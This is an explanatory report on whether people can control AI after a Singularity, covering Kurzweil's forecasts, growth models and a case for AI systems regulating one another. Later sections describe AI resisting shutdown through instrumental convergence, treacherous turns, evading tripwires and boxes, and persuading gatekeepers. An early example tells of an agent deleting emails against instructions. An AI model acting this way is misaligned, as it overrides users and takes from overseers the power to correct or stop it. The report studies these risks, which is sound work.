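# Human control of AI after a Singularity, and the case for AI systems regulating one another

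## What do the Singularity and control of AI mean?

The Singularity is a hypothetical period of technological change so fast that people can no longer follow or predict it. Most accounts trace it to artificial intelligence, because once AI systems design better AI systems than people can, progress no longer depends on human researchers. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) set the date at 2045 in *A singularity q + a*. People who cannot follow what a machine is doing are in a poor position to correct it. One answer, which the science-fiction writer David Brin has argued most fully, is to have AI systems of similar ability keep each other in check. Some go further and hold that nothing else could work, a strong claim whose key words have several meanings.

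### Three senses of the Singularity

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name "Singularity" to mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, often because its value goes to infinity. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history, telling his colleague Stanislaw Ulam that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and adds that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, without machines smarter than people.

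*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The British mathematician I. J. Good defined this as a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any person. It could therefore design a better machine, which would in turn be a better designer. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. He attached the condition, which Vinge quotes in full, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

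Good's sense of the Singularity is a loop in which each gain in ability speeds up the next. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, accepted the loop but used the term for the point at which it defeats human foresight and "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Part of his evidence came from science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully. They had once been able to place the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but by the 1990s they found that it began much sooner. Vinge's version does not strictly need AI. He also listed computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain as routes to superhuman intelligence.

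In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the Singularity as the culmination of a merger of human thought with human technology, after which no distinction remains between person and machine. In the shorter question-and-answer text, he says it starts when technical progress becomes too fast for "unenhanced human intelligence" to follow. People who have added machine intelligence to their own brains could presumably keep up, so the wall that Vinge describes would block only those who had not. Kurzweil is also more confident than Vinge that people today can reason about life after the Singularity. He compares this to physicists drawing conclusions about the inside of black holes without having visited one.

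A Singularity can happen in one of these senses without happening in the others. An intelligence explosion could happen in a data centre while human brains stayed as they are, and people could merge with their machines over a century without any explosion. The problem of control also differs between the senses. In Good's account, people face a separate machine that is far more capable than they are, and control depends on whether it is docile. If Vinge is right, nobody can guarantee before the Singularity that any method of control will work after it. Kurzweil's merger blurs the line between overseer and overseen, though anyone who stays unenhanced would still face the problem of control.

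"Singularity" also has a looser meaning that has little to do with control of AI. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* notes that Singularity University, a teaching organisation in the United States, uses the word for the rapid disruption of an industry, as when digital photography displaced film.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. A superintelligence is an AI far better than people in nearly every field; Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is an early name for this. The difference matters for control because good engineers can check the work of an AGI that merely matches them at engineering, but no comparable group of people can check a superintelligence's work. The intelligence explosion is the usual account of how AGI might turn into superintelligence,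 and a person can accept that AGI is possible while doubting that step.

Vinge distinguishes two ways a machine can exceed people. Weak superhumanity means a mind of roughly human quality that runs much faster, and strong superhumanity means a mind that thinks at a qualitatively higher level. He doubts that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. He thinks most speculation assumes weak superhumanity, but that strong superhumanity would be the better guide to a world after the Singularity.

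### Four kinds of control

In this report, control is the power to direct, correct or stop an AI system, even when it is inclined to do otherwise. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) collected more than thirty published definitions of the "control problem" and related terms. Some require only that an AI do the right thing, while others require that it stay strictly under human control. A system could meet the first standard but fail the second if it behaved well of its own accord but nobody could restrain it. A system could also be under strict human control and do the wrong thing. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) defines control as one system's ability to influence another toward the outcomes the first wants, and notes that this is not enough for safety, since people often want unsafe things.

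Four activities go under the name of control, and it helps to keep them apart.

Giving orders is the most familiar form of control. Yampolskiy distinguishes degrees of it using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car takes the words literally and brakes. Under implicit control, it applies common sense first, and so might look for a safe place to pull over. Under aligned control, it also tries to infer why the passenger wants to stop. Under delegated control, it acts on its own judgement of what is best for the passenger in the long run, and the order has little effect. Each step makes the machine more useful to someone who gives clumsy orders, but also shifts some of the deciding from the person to the machine.

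Overseeing conduct means watching what a system does, understanding it well enough to judge it, and intervening in time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk, and they measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces harm. In their medical example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses from an AI tool that reads brain scans, while a safety officer watches for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy. Neither has to approve every scan. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) includes this in its definition of oversight, under which an overseer can intervene but does not have to take part in each decision. A person who merely rubber-stamps a machine's outputs does have to take part, yet provides no meaningful oversight. Gaube and colleagues regard that kind of arrangement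 as the most serious failure, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

Stopping an AI system is narrower than controlling it. Stopping it requires a working off switch and someone able to use it, but not an understanding of why the system is misbehaving. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *The Oversight Game* (2025), defines control as the ability to oversee a system and "adjust or halt its behavior if it is acting in unwanted ways".

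Shaping a system's goals in advance differs from other forms of control because the work happens before the system runs. If it succeeds, the system is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its makers intend and behaves well without anyone forcing it. Yampolskiy reports a common division between methods that limit what a machine can do, such as confinement and off-switches, and methods that shape its motivations. He writes that researchers generally treat the limits as temporary, and that motivation probably has to be built in at the design stage. A designer who gets the goals wrong may therefore have to fall back on orders, oversight and the off-switch.

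A small accident in February 2026 shows how a person can keep one kind of control and lose another. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out an AI agent called OpenClaw on her email. (An agent is a program that acts on a user's behalf as well as answering questions.) She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", as TechBriefly (2026) reports. The agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails without asking. Yue could see this happening but could not stop it from her phone, as she wrote on X in words reproduced by PC Gamer. She ran to her desktop computer to intervene.

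Yue's order and the remote stop had both failed, but she could still monitor the agent, and with physical access she could halt it. The agent did not have to be hostile for this to happen. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue's explanation is that the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its working record to save space. An instruction can be lost from the condensed version.

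### Four ways oversight can become infeasible

Yue could outrun her machine, and the worry is that people could not outrun a superintelligence. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on earlier work to list what an effective overseer needs: causal power over the system, epistemic access (knowing enough about what it is doing), self-control, and appropriate intentions. Self-control and intentions depend on the overseer, however able the machine is, but causal power and epistemic access also depend on the machine, and a sufficiently advanced system could remove them in at least four ways.

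An AI system could think too fast for humans to control. Suppose a system thinks at 1,000 times human speed, and a committee takes one week to decide whether to let it continue. In that week the system does 1,000 weeks of thinking, or a little over 19 years. The same multiplication gives the other entries below. Vinge argued that confinement would not work by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

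| Human time | At 1,000 times human speed | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| One hour | 42 days | 114 years |
| One week | 19 years | 19,000 years |

The figures measure only thinking. Chemical reactions and deliveries still take as long as before, so a fast system that has to act in the physical world spends much of its time waiting, though it can plan while it waits.

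A system could also be too hard to understand, and more time does not help with that. An overseer who can pause the machine for a year still has to tell a good plan from a bad one. With Vinge's strong superhumanity, the overseer might be no more able to understand the reasons for a plan than a dog is to understand a contract.

AI systems may be too numerous for people to check, even if each is slow and easy to follow. If 10,000 agents each make one decision an hour, and a person needs one minute to check each decision, checking them all would take about 167 people working without a break. Reviewers could check only a sample, but most decisions would then go unreviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that its authors know of no work on how human reviewers could keep up when AI systems produce code and experiments in bulk.

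Finally, a system could be too powerful to stop, even if its overseers noticed the problem in time and fully understood it. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and says this could happen if systems became able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans.

Any one of these problems is enough to make oversight fail, and they need different remedies. Slowing a machine down gives reviewers more time, but doesn't help if they can't follow its reasoning. A larger staff helps when there is too much to review, but it still can't stop a machine if the off switch doesn't work.

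### The argument for peer regulation

In peer regulation, AI systems of similar ability detect, report and punish each other's misconduct.

1. Superintelligence may arrive.
2. If it does, people will not be able to oversee it.
3. Only AI systems of similar ability could oversee it.
4. Nothing else would protect people once their own oversight had failed.
5. So peer regulation is the only viable option.

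Premise 1 does not depend on a specific date. Someone who thinks 2045 is far too early can still accept it, as long as superintelligence is likely enough to be worth preparing for. Premise 2 requires only one of the four kinds of infeasibility, but it must be one that people cannot overcome through engineering, for instance by using weaker AI tools to help them judge stronger ones.

Premise 3 is about who could oversee an AI. Another AI of similar ability would run at a similar speed and could follow the same reasoning, so the obstacles to human oversight would not automatically prevent oversight by that AI. Kurzweil gave a related answer in 2005 when asked what would protect people from a pathological AI. He replied that it "would have to be a yet more intelligent AI". The questioner then asked whether that AI would need a still smarter guardian, and so on without end. Peer regulation avoids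 this regress by having AI systems watch one another, with none at the top.

Premise 4 covers protections that do not rely on an overseer. These would include shaping a system's goals so well in advance that it needs no watching, deciding never to build superintelligence, and Kurzweil's merger, if it let people keep pace with their machines. The word "only" in the conclusion depends on all of these failing. The word "viable" depends on AI systems that can restrain one another actually doing so, and for people's benefit.

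## What does Kurzweil predict, and how strong is his case?

The argument for peer regulation starts from the premise that superintelligence may arrive. Kurzweil goes further and predicts that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that the Singularity will come in 2045. He derives both dates from a theory of how technology grows, and his admirers also cite his forecasting record. The theory fits a real trend in the price of computing, but it leaves open whether AI can improve itself at an accelerating rate. A tentative estimate from September 2026 suggests that it cannot yet.

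### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that technological progress speeds up because each stage of a technology supplies the tools for building the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design better ones. Investment creates a second feedback loop in his account. When a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, and the rate of growth itself rises. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and finds the same acceleration in both: the first cells took billions of years to develop, while *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands.

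Kurzweil thinks most forecasters extend the present pace of change because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He estimated in 2001 that the pace was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A steady doubling every ten years gives about 14,800, so he presumably expected the doubling time to shrink as well. Nobody has a unit for "a year of progress", so these numbers illustrate his idea but don't test it.

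Computing is a better test. Kurzweil took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last part of this history. Before integrated circuits, machines used mechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and the price of computing fell throughout.

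In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil states the law more narrowly. He writes that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design.

### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil first predicted in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he still held to that date in 2024. To pass, a machine must converse by text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. He argues that a machine able to pass would already outdo the best people in most fields and would have to hide it, because solving any mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a blunter version, in which AI by 2029 can "do everything that any human being can do". Both versions predict at least that AGI will exist by then.

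Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a calculation about hardware. In 2005 he put the capacity of a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or 10²⁶ for ten billion people. He expected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the world would be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the computing added in one year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He considered that change profound enough to call the Singularity. But the calculation gives no reason to choose a billion as the threshold. With capacity doubling every year, a threshold of a million would have put the Singularity ten years earlier.

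Kurzweil acknowledged in 2001 that hardware alone does not make a machine intelligent. He thought the most promising source of software was the brain, which scientists would scan and copy, eventually with robots the size of blood cells. He also expected computers to learn to read during the 2010s and then work through the world's literature. This second prediction is much closer to how developers built the language models that he cites in 2024 as signs of progress.

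The hardware trend has continued more slowly than Kurzweil projected. He now gives a doubling time of about sixteen months and reports that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. Doubling every year over those roughly eighteen years would have multiplied it by about 260,000. His new chart shows a roughly straight line from 1939 to 2023 on a logarithmic scale, which means a constant rate of growth, whereas in 2001 he stressed that the line curved upward.

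In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. If he was right about 2023, getting from one brain to ten billion would take about 33 doublings, which at sixteen months each would last until about 2067 rather than 2049. He still gives 2045 as the date for the Singularity, and now describes it as the year by which people will have extended their minds many millions of times over by merging with AI.

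### How strongly does progress feed on itself?

A small model helps to show what Kurzweil and his critics disagree about. Let *I* be the ability of AI systems, and let its growth depend on how much ability there already is:

dI/dt = c · I^p

The constant *c* sets the overall speed. The exponent *p* measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. Doubling ability doubles the pace of improvement if *p* is 1, raises it by 41% if *p* is 0.5, and nearly triples it if *p* is 1.5.

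Kurzweil derives his law with *p* equal to 1. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Knowledge *W* therefore follows dW/dt = kW, which gives W = W₀e^(kt), ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time.

Kurzweil then adds spending on computing to the model. If spending starts at 1 and also grows exponentially, at a rate *g*, the equation becomes dW/dt = k·e^(gt)·W. Its solution is W = W₀·exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)], an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth. It eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential but is finite at every date.

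Each case in the table starts at *I* = 1, with *c* = 0.5 a year. In the column with growing resources, spending rises by about 28% a year.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1, growing resources | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 9.3 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | 31 | no bound |

After one year the four cases are hard to tell apart. With *p* = 0.5, ability is (1 + t/4)², and each doubling takes longer than the last. With *p* = 1, it is e^(t/2), and every doubling takes about 1.4 years. With *p* = 1.5, it is 1/(1 − t/4)², so each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula goes to infinity at four years. For any *p* above 1, this happens at time 1/((p − 1)c). No real quantity becomes infinite, so in practice the formula means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

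Kurzweil borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics, but he doubts that *p* is above 1. He works through that case and observes that even dW/dt = W² produces a singularity at a finite date. He sets it aside because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because his data fit a double exponential. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) explains that he has in mind a black hole's event horizon, which is hard to see past although nothing there is infinite.

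A *p* below 1 would give people much more time to notice problems and respond to them, but it would not rule out superintelligence. With *p* = 0.5, ability still grows 121-fold in forty years. The value of *p* depends on how one measures ability, which has no natural unit. An increase that looks explosive on one scale can look steady on another, so an estimate of *p* means little without a stated measure.

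### Limits and milestones

The historian Michael Bess thinks that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. In *Appendix L*, he supposes that progress doubles in fourteen years, then again in seven, with each interval half the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then have to fit into 28 years. This is a fair objection to growth with *p* above 1, but it doesn't apply to the double exponential in Kurzweil's equations, where the intervals shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite.

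Even ordinary exponential growth usually runs into a limit. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run out of food and space, so their numbers follow an S-curve, rising quickly and then leveling off. Kurzweil uses this example and accepts that every particular technology follows an S-curve. But he argues that engineers move to a new technology when the old one nears its limit, so a series of S-curves adds up to one long exponential. Computing had already gone through four such changes. He expects the limits set by matter and energy to become a problem only in a couple of centuries.

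Four successful changes in computing technology are some evidence that a fifth will come, but they do not guarantee it. Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would take over. In 2024 he still wrote that transistors would be replaced in the future.

His longer history, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, is weaker evidence because it depends on which events count as milestones. People remember recent inventions in detail and the distant past in outline. Someone might list the telephone, radio and television separately but lump together thousands of years of stone tools. Such a list would show acceleration even if progress had been steady. Kurzweil's best available reply is that information technologies don't need such lists, because memory, communication speeds and DNA sequencing can be measured precisely. This supports the trend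 in computing, but it leaves him with a narrower law. Cheaper computing is not the same as faster progress in general, and it doesn't show how much intelligence each extra calculation adds.

### Diminishing returns and AI that does AI research

Discoveries in a field tend to get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis around this problem. It measures feedback by an elasticity, here the percentage change in the speed at which a technology improves when its existing level rises by 1%. This elasticity is *p* in the growth model above. The paper reports that it is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that steady progress has required ever more research effort.

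Kurzweil's main example, semiconductors, is awkward for his argument. The price of computing fell exponentially, but an elasticity below 1 means that the technology's own progress did not sustain the decline. It continued because the number of researchers kept growing. Kurzweil's second loop, in which success attracts more investment, may explain most of the progress that he credits to the first.

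The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* extends the argument from diminishing returns into a broader case against an intelligence explosion. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest part of a process can hold up the rest, and that intelligence has grown much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He considers sustained explosive growth an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

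People who expect an explosion can reply that past technologies, such as semiconductors, never replaced the scientists who designed them, whereas a sufficiently good AI could replace AI researchers. Research effort would then grow as the technology improved, and this might outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues put this reply into their model. They distinguish the capabilities of AI systems from algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. Efficiency has improved quickly. By one measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about two and a half times a year. Better algorithms affect later progress in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Progress accelerates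 without outside help if

(direct effect of algorithms on further progress) + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on further progress) > 1

where each effect is an elasticity. Take some invented numbers. Let the direct effect be 0.4, and suppose that a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%. If a 1% gain in capability then speeds up research by 0.8%, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and growth gradually fades. If the same gain speeds up research by 1.5%, the total is 1.15, and growth accelerates. AI helps with research in both cases, so showing that it helps cannot settle the matter.

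Fully automating AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion either. I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because new ideas would get harder to find for automated researchers too. They might also lack enough computing power to run experiments, enough good data or enough chips to train new models. If AI can do most of the work but lacks a researcher's sense of which problems are promising, human labour could be the bottleneck.

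*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) identifies two more points where the feedback loop could fail. An AI may improve at general tasks without improving at the research tasks that hold up development, and more research output may not produce better systems. The existence of a feedback loop therefore "supplies no growth law by itself".

Cunningham and colleagues also try to estimate the strength of the loop from existing data. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They calculate that AI progress would accelerate by itself only if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain compounds to 2.4 times the starting productivity, while a 15% gain compounds to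 about four times.

On these figures, AI speeds up AI research but does not yet sustain its own acceleration. The estimate rests partly on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. They also find that the return per point has risen lately, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold in the near future. People who expect an explosion soon and people who doubt it could both accept the 9% figure but disagree about whether the return will keep rising or a shortage of electricity, money or chips will hold it down first.

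A faster loop might also have narrower effects than the word "superintelligence" suggests. AI systems could become very good at improving algorithms without improving as much at medicine, politics or running a business. Cunningham and colleagues add that the elasticities can change, so an acceleration might end at the next bottleneck. Even a brief acceleration could take AI past human ability in some fields before people had adjusted.

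None of this supports 2045 in particular. Kurzweil bases his date on the price of computing, while the current argument depends on how much research AI can do and what that research achieves. Superintelligence could arrive well before 2045 if the loop of AI improving AI strengthens, or long after if it stalls. Premise 1 of the argument for peer regulation holds either way.

### How good is Kurzweil's record?

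Even if the theory leaves the dates uncertain, a good forecasting record might be a reason to take them seriously. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil reviewed about twenty-five years of his forecasts, including 147 for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He told Fortune (2017) that 86% of the 147 were correct, and 78% "exactly to the year". In a comparison of well-known futurists, Luu quotes the counts behind this claim, which are 115 correct predictions and another 12 for which Kurzweil also gives himself credit.

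Kurzweil scored higher in another of his tallies for the same book. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* lists 108 predictions, of which he judged 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", a combined 94%. The number of predictions evidently depends on how one divides the text.

Independent graders have been much harsher. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that nine assessors marked 42% of the predictions they examined true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers found only 30% true and 57% false.

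| Grader | True, or nearly so |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 108 predictions | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 147 predictions | 86% |
| Nine assessors | 42% |
| Second volunteer group | 30% |

Much of the gap comes from how graders treat near misses. Kurzweil gives himself credit for "essentially correct" predictions, which a stricter grader may mark wrong. Many forecasts also combine several claims. Suppose Kurzweil predicts that a device will exist, that most people will own one and that it will have replaced something else. A generous grader might pass the prediction if only the first claim came true, while a strict one would require all three. Vague wording leaves more to the grader's judgement, and IEEE Spectrum calls grading the predictions "difficult and contentious".

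Easy predictions, by contrast, raise the score. An assessor writing in *What are the most interesting and useful conclusions we can reasonably draw* discusses Kurzweil's forecast that local roads would still be conventional in 2009. The assessor counted it as correct because, although it seems trivial now, it might not have seemed so in 1999. For this reason the assessor recommends using the independent percentages only for comparison with Kurzweil's own. A score of 42% would be impressive for bold predictions but poor for safe ones.

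The comparison shows that Kurzweil's own figures are no guide to how often neutral readers will think him right. When Fortune asked him for a prediction that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009. They did reach the roads, but later than he predicted. An error in timing matters a great deal for the Singularity, because he predicts the year it will happen. He made his forecasts for 2009 about a decade ahead, whereas in 2005 he was predicting the Singularity forty years ahead, so even a perfect record for 2009 would be little evidence that he is right about the Singularity.

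### Kurzweil on danger and control

Kurzweil is often optimistic about the future, but he does not expect people to keep machines under control. In 2001 he wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control" and dispel the illusion that people can pull the plug. In 2005 he added that there could be no absolute protection against AI at or above human level. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, also argues that no one would fully understand most of a superintelligence's decisions. He compares them to the strategy of a Go program far beyond the best human player, which the world champion would not fully grasp even if the program explained it.

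His reasoning is clearest where he compares AI with nanotechnology. One proposed safeguard against tiny self-replicating robots is the "broadcast architecture", in which a robot cannot copy itself without fetching instructions from a secure server. If this safeguard works, it is because the robots are too simple to find a way around it, but an intelligent machine could look for one. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard quotes Kurzweil's conclusion that "greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent measures" devised by a lesser one.

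Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, replies that this holds only for a machine that wants to get round the safeguards. Designers could try to build AI systems without that wish. To deal with systems that other people build badly, he proposes that society invest in AIs that comply with the rules and can "detect and eliminate" those that do not. This is an early form of peer regulation. Hibbard points out that Kurzweil recommends the same kind of defence against dangerous nanotechnology, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. Neither of them shows how to ensure that the supposedly compliant systems do comply, and for Kurzweil that is the main difficulty. He thought in 2005 that nobody could yet guarantee that a future AI would share human values.

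If no safeguard is absolute, one option is to give up the technology. The computer scientist Bill Joy proposed something of the kind in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a magazine article on the dangers of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Kurzweil took the dangers seriously, and he defended Joy against a Nobel laureate who thought that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. But he rejected abandoning whole fields. He argued that this would deny people cures for disease, economically ruin any country or company that tried it, and drive research underground, where the least responsible people would end up with all the expertise. The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) quotes him as saying that the technologies "cannot be stopped" and that the real task is to develop laws and defences in time.

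Kurzweil does accept narrower limits, and supported a guideline under which nanotechnologists would not build machines able to replicate in the natural environment. He also saw a role for regulators and police surveillance. His model for defence was the response to computer viruses, which had never wiped out the networks they infect because people kept developing countermeasures. He conceded that computer viruses are rarely deadly, but thought people would respond far more seriously to a deadly threat. The analogy is less reassuring for superintelligence, because antivirus programmers can take their time studying a virus and issue a fix after the first infections. Neither may be possible against an opponent that thinks faster than they do.

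For AI, Kurzweil puts more trust in who holds the technology than in any technical barrier. He wants its powers to be "broadly distributed" because he thinks its actions would then reflect the values of all people. He also hopes the market will help, because companies build AI to solve people's problems and each step towards superintelligence has to find customers. In 2005 he warned that secret government programmes, and the underground research they would provoke, would be less stable than open development. He expects people to merge with the machines, so that AI "will *be* us".

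Hibbard asks, "But which of us?", because the rich and powerful would get the technology first and could decide whether to share it. He adds that nobody would have preferred an open market in nuclear weapons. Kurzweil himself did not always favour openness. In October 2005 he and Joy publicly opposed publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Spreading AI widely would prevent a monopoly, but it would also put dangerous abilities into more hands. Kurzweil grants that an AI capable of stopping a nuclear attack could also help to launch one. Whether wide distribution is safer depends on whether the many holders of AI can restrain one another.

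## Why might people be unable to control a superintelligence?

Kurzweil believes that a greater intelligence will always get round the safeguards of a lesser one. This is close to the second premise of the argument for peer regulation, that people will not be able to oversee a superintelligence. Philosophers and AI researchers have defended this premise by asking what a very capable system would have reason to do. Their argument gives serious grounds for worry, though each of its steps is open to dispute. Some computer scientists have gone further and tried to prove, from the mathematics of computation, that control is impossible. Their proof is valid, but it shows only that no single test can correctly identify harmful programs in every case, and people could control a particular machine without such a test.

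### Why a machine might resist being switched off

The practical argument starts from instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), building on work by Steve Omohundro. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more money, computing power and information. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. Even without any fear of death, the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.

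Suppose an agent earns 1 point for every step it works and nothing after a shutdown, and values each step at 99% of the one before. Staying on forever is then worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 points. If the agent cares only about its total and expects someone to switch it off now, it will disable the switch whenever doing so loses it fewer than 100 points. This is true whether it earns the points by making coffee or by doing cancer research. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves more broadly that no single reward score can make agents meet all the standard conditions for accepting correction in every environment where they can tamper with their own rewards and earn points even in catastrophes.

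Bostrom pairs instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence is in principle compatible with any final goal. If he is right, people cannot assume that a machine will become kinder as it becomes more intelligent.

Neither claim implies that a superintelligence will resist. Other reasons can outweigh a reason to stay on. A system whose task ends in five minutes gains little from acquiring a factory, and one that cares most about obeying its operators has a strong reason to leave its off switch working. The argument therefore also needs a claim about which goals developers are likely to produce.

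The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build one with anything like current methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, explain why in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train a large network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and many different sets of goals could produce the same behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food but produced people who also enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy.

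The comparison shows that good behaviour in training does not guarantee that a system has the goals its developers intended. It is weaker evidence of how much the system's goals will differ from the intended ones, or of whether a small difference would be enough to make the system fight its overseers.

### Why safeguards might fail

A more capable system could foresee its overseers' countermeasures. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises Bostrom's four types of methods for limiting what a machine can do. Boxing cuts the machine off from the world. Incentives make it depend on a reward that people control. Stunting gives it poor hardware or data, and tripwires shut it down automatically at signs of danger.

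A clever machine could undermine most of these controls. It might learn what sets off a tripwire and avoid doing it. If it didn't trust people to give it the promised reward, it might take control of the reward itself. A boxed machine that can communicate might persuade someone to let it out. Yudkowsky tested this in 2002 by playing a confined AI in a text conversation with a volunteer gatekeeper, and he reports that he persuaded the gatekeeper to release him. He never released the conversations, so nobody can judge whether the same arguments would work on a trained guard. Yampolskiy has proposed allowing a boxed machine to answer only yes or no. This would make persuasion harder but, like stunting, would also make the machine much less useful.

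Tests before release may not reveal that a machine has bad goals. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which such a machine behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it, and stops behaving well once they can't. If a machine reasons this way, its good behaviour in the laboratory doesn't show how it will behave when people can no longer correct it.

MIRI expects the gap in ability between people and a superintelligence to be large. It points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Within a year, Go AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Yudkowsky has often used chess to argue that a person can be confident of losing to a much stronger player without being able to predict a single move. On this view, being unable to describe in detail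 how a superintelligence would escape is no reason to think that it couldn't.

### Dependence

An off switch protects people only if they can use it without causing a disaster. Suppose hospitals, banks and power companies hand more of their work to an AI each year because it does the work well. After twenty years, few employees remember how to do that work, so shutting the AI down would stop the services too. If problems with the AI appear only then, people may have to choose between keeping an AI they distrust and losing those services.

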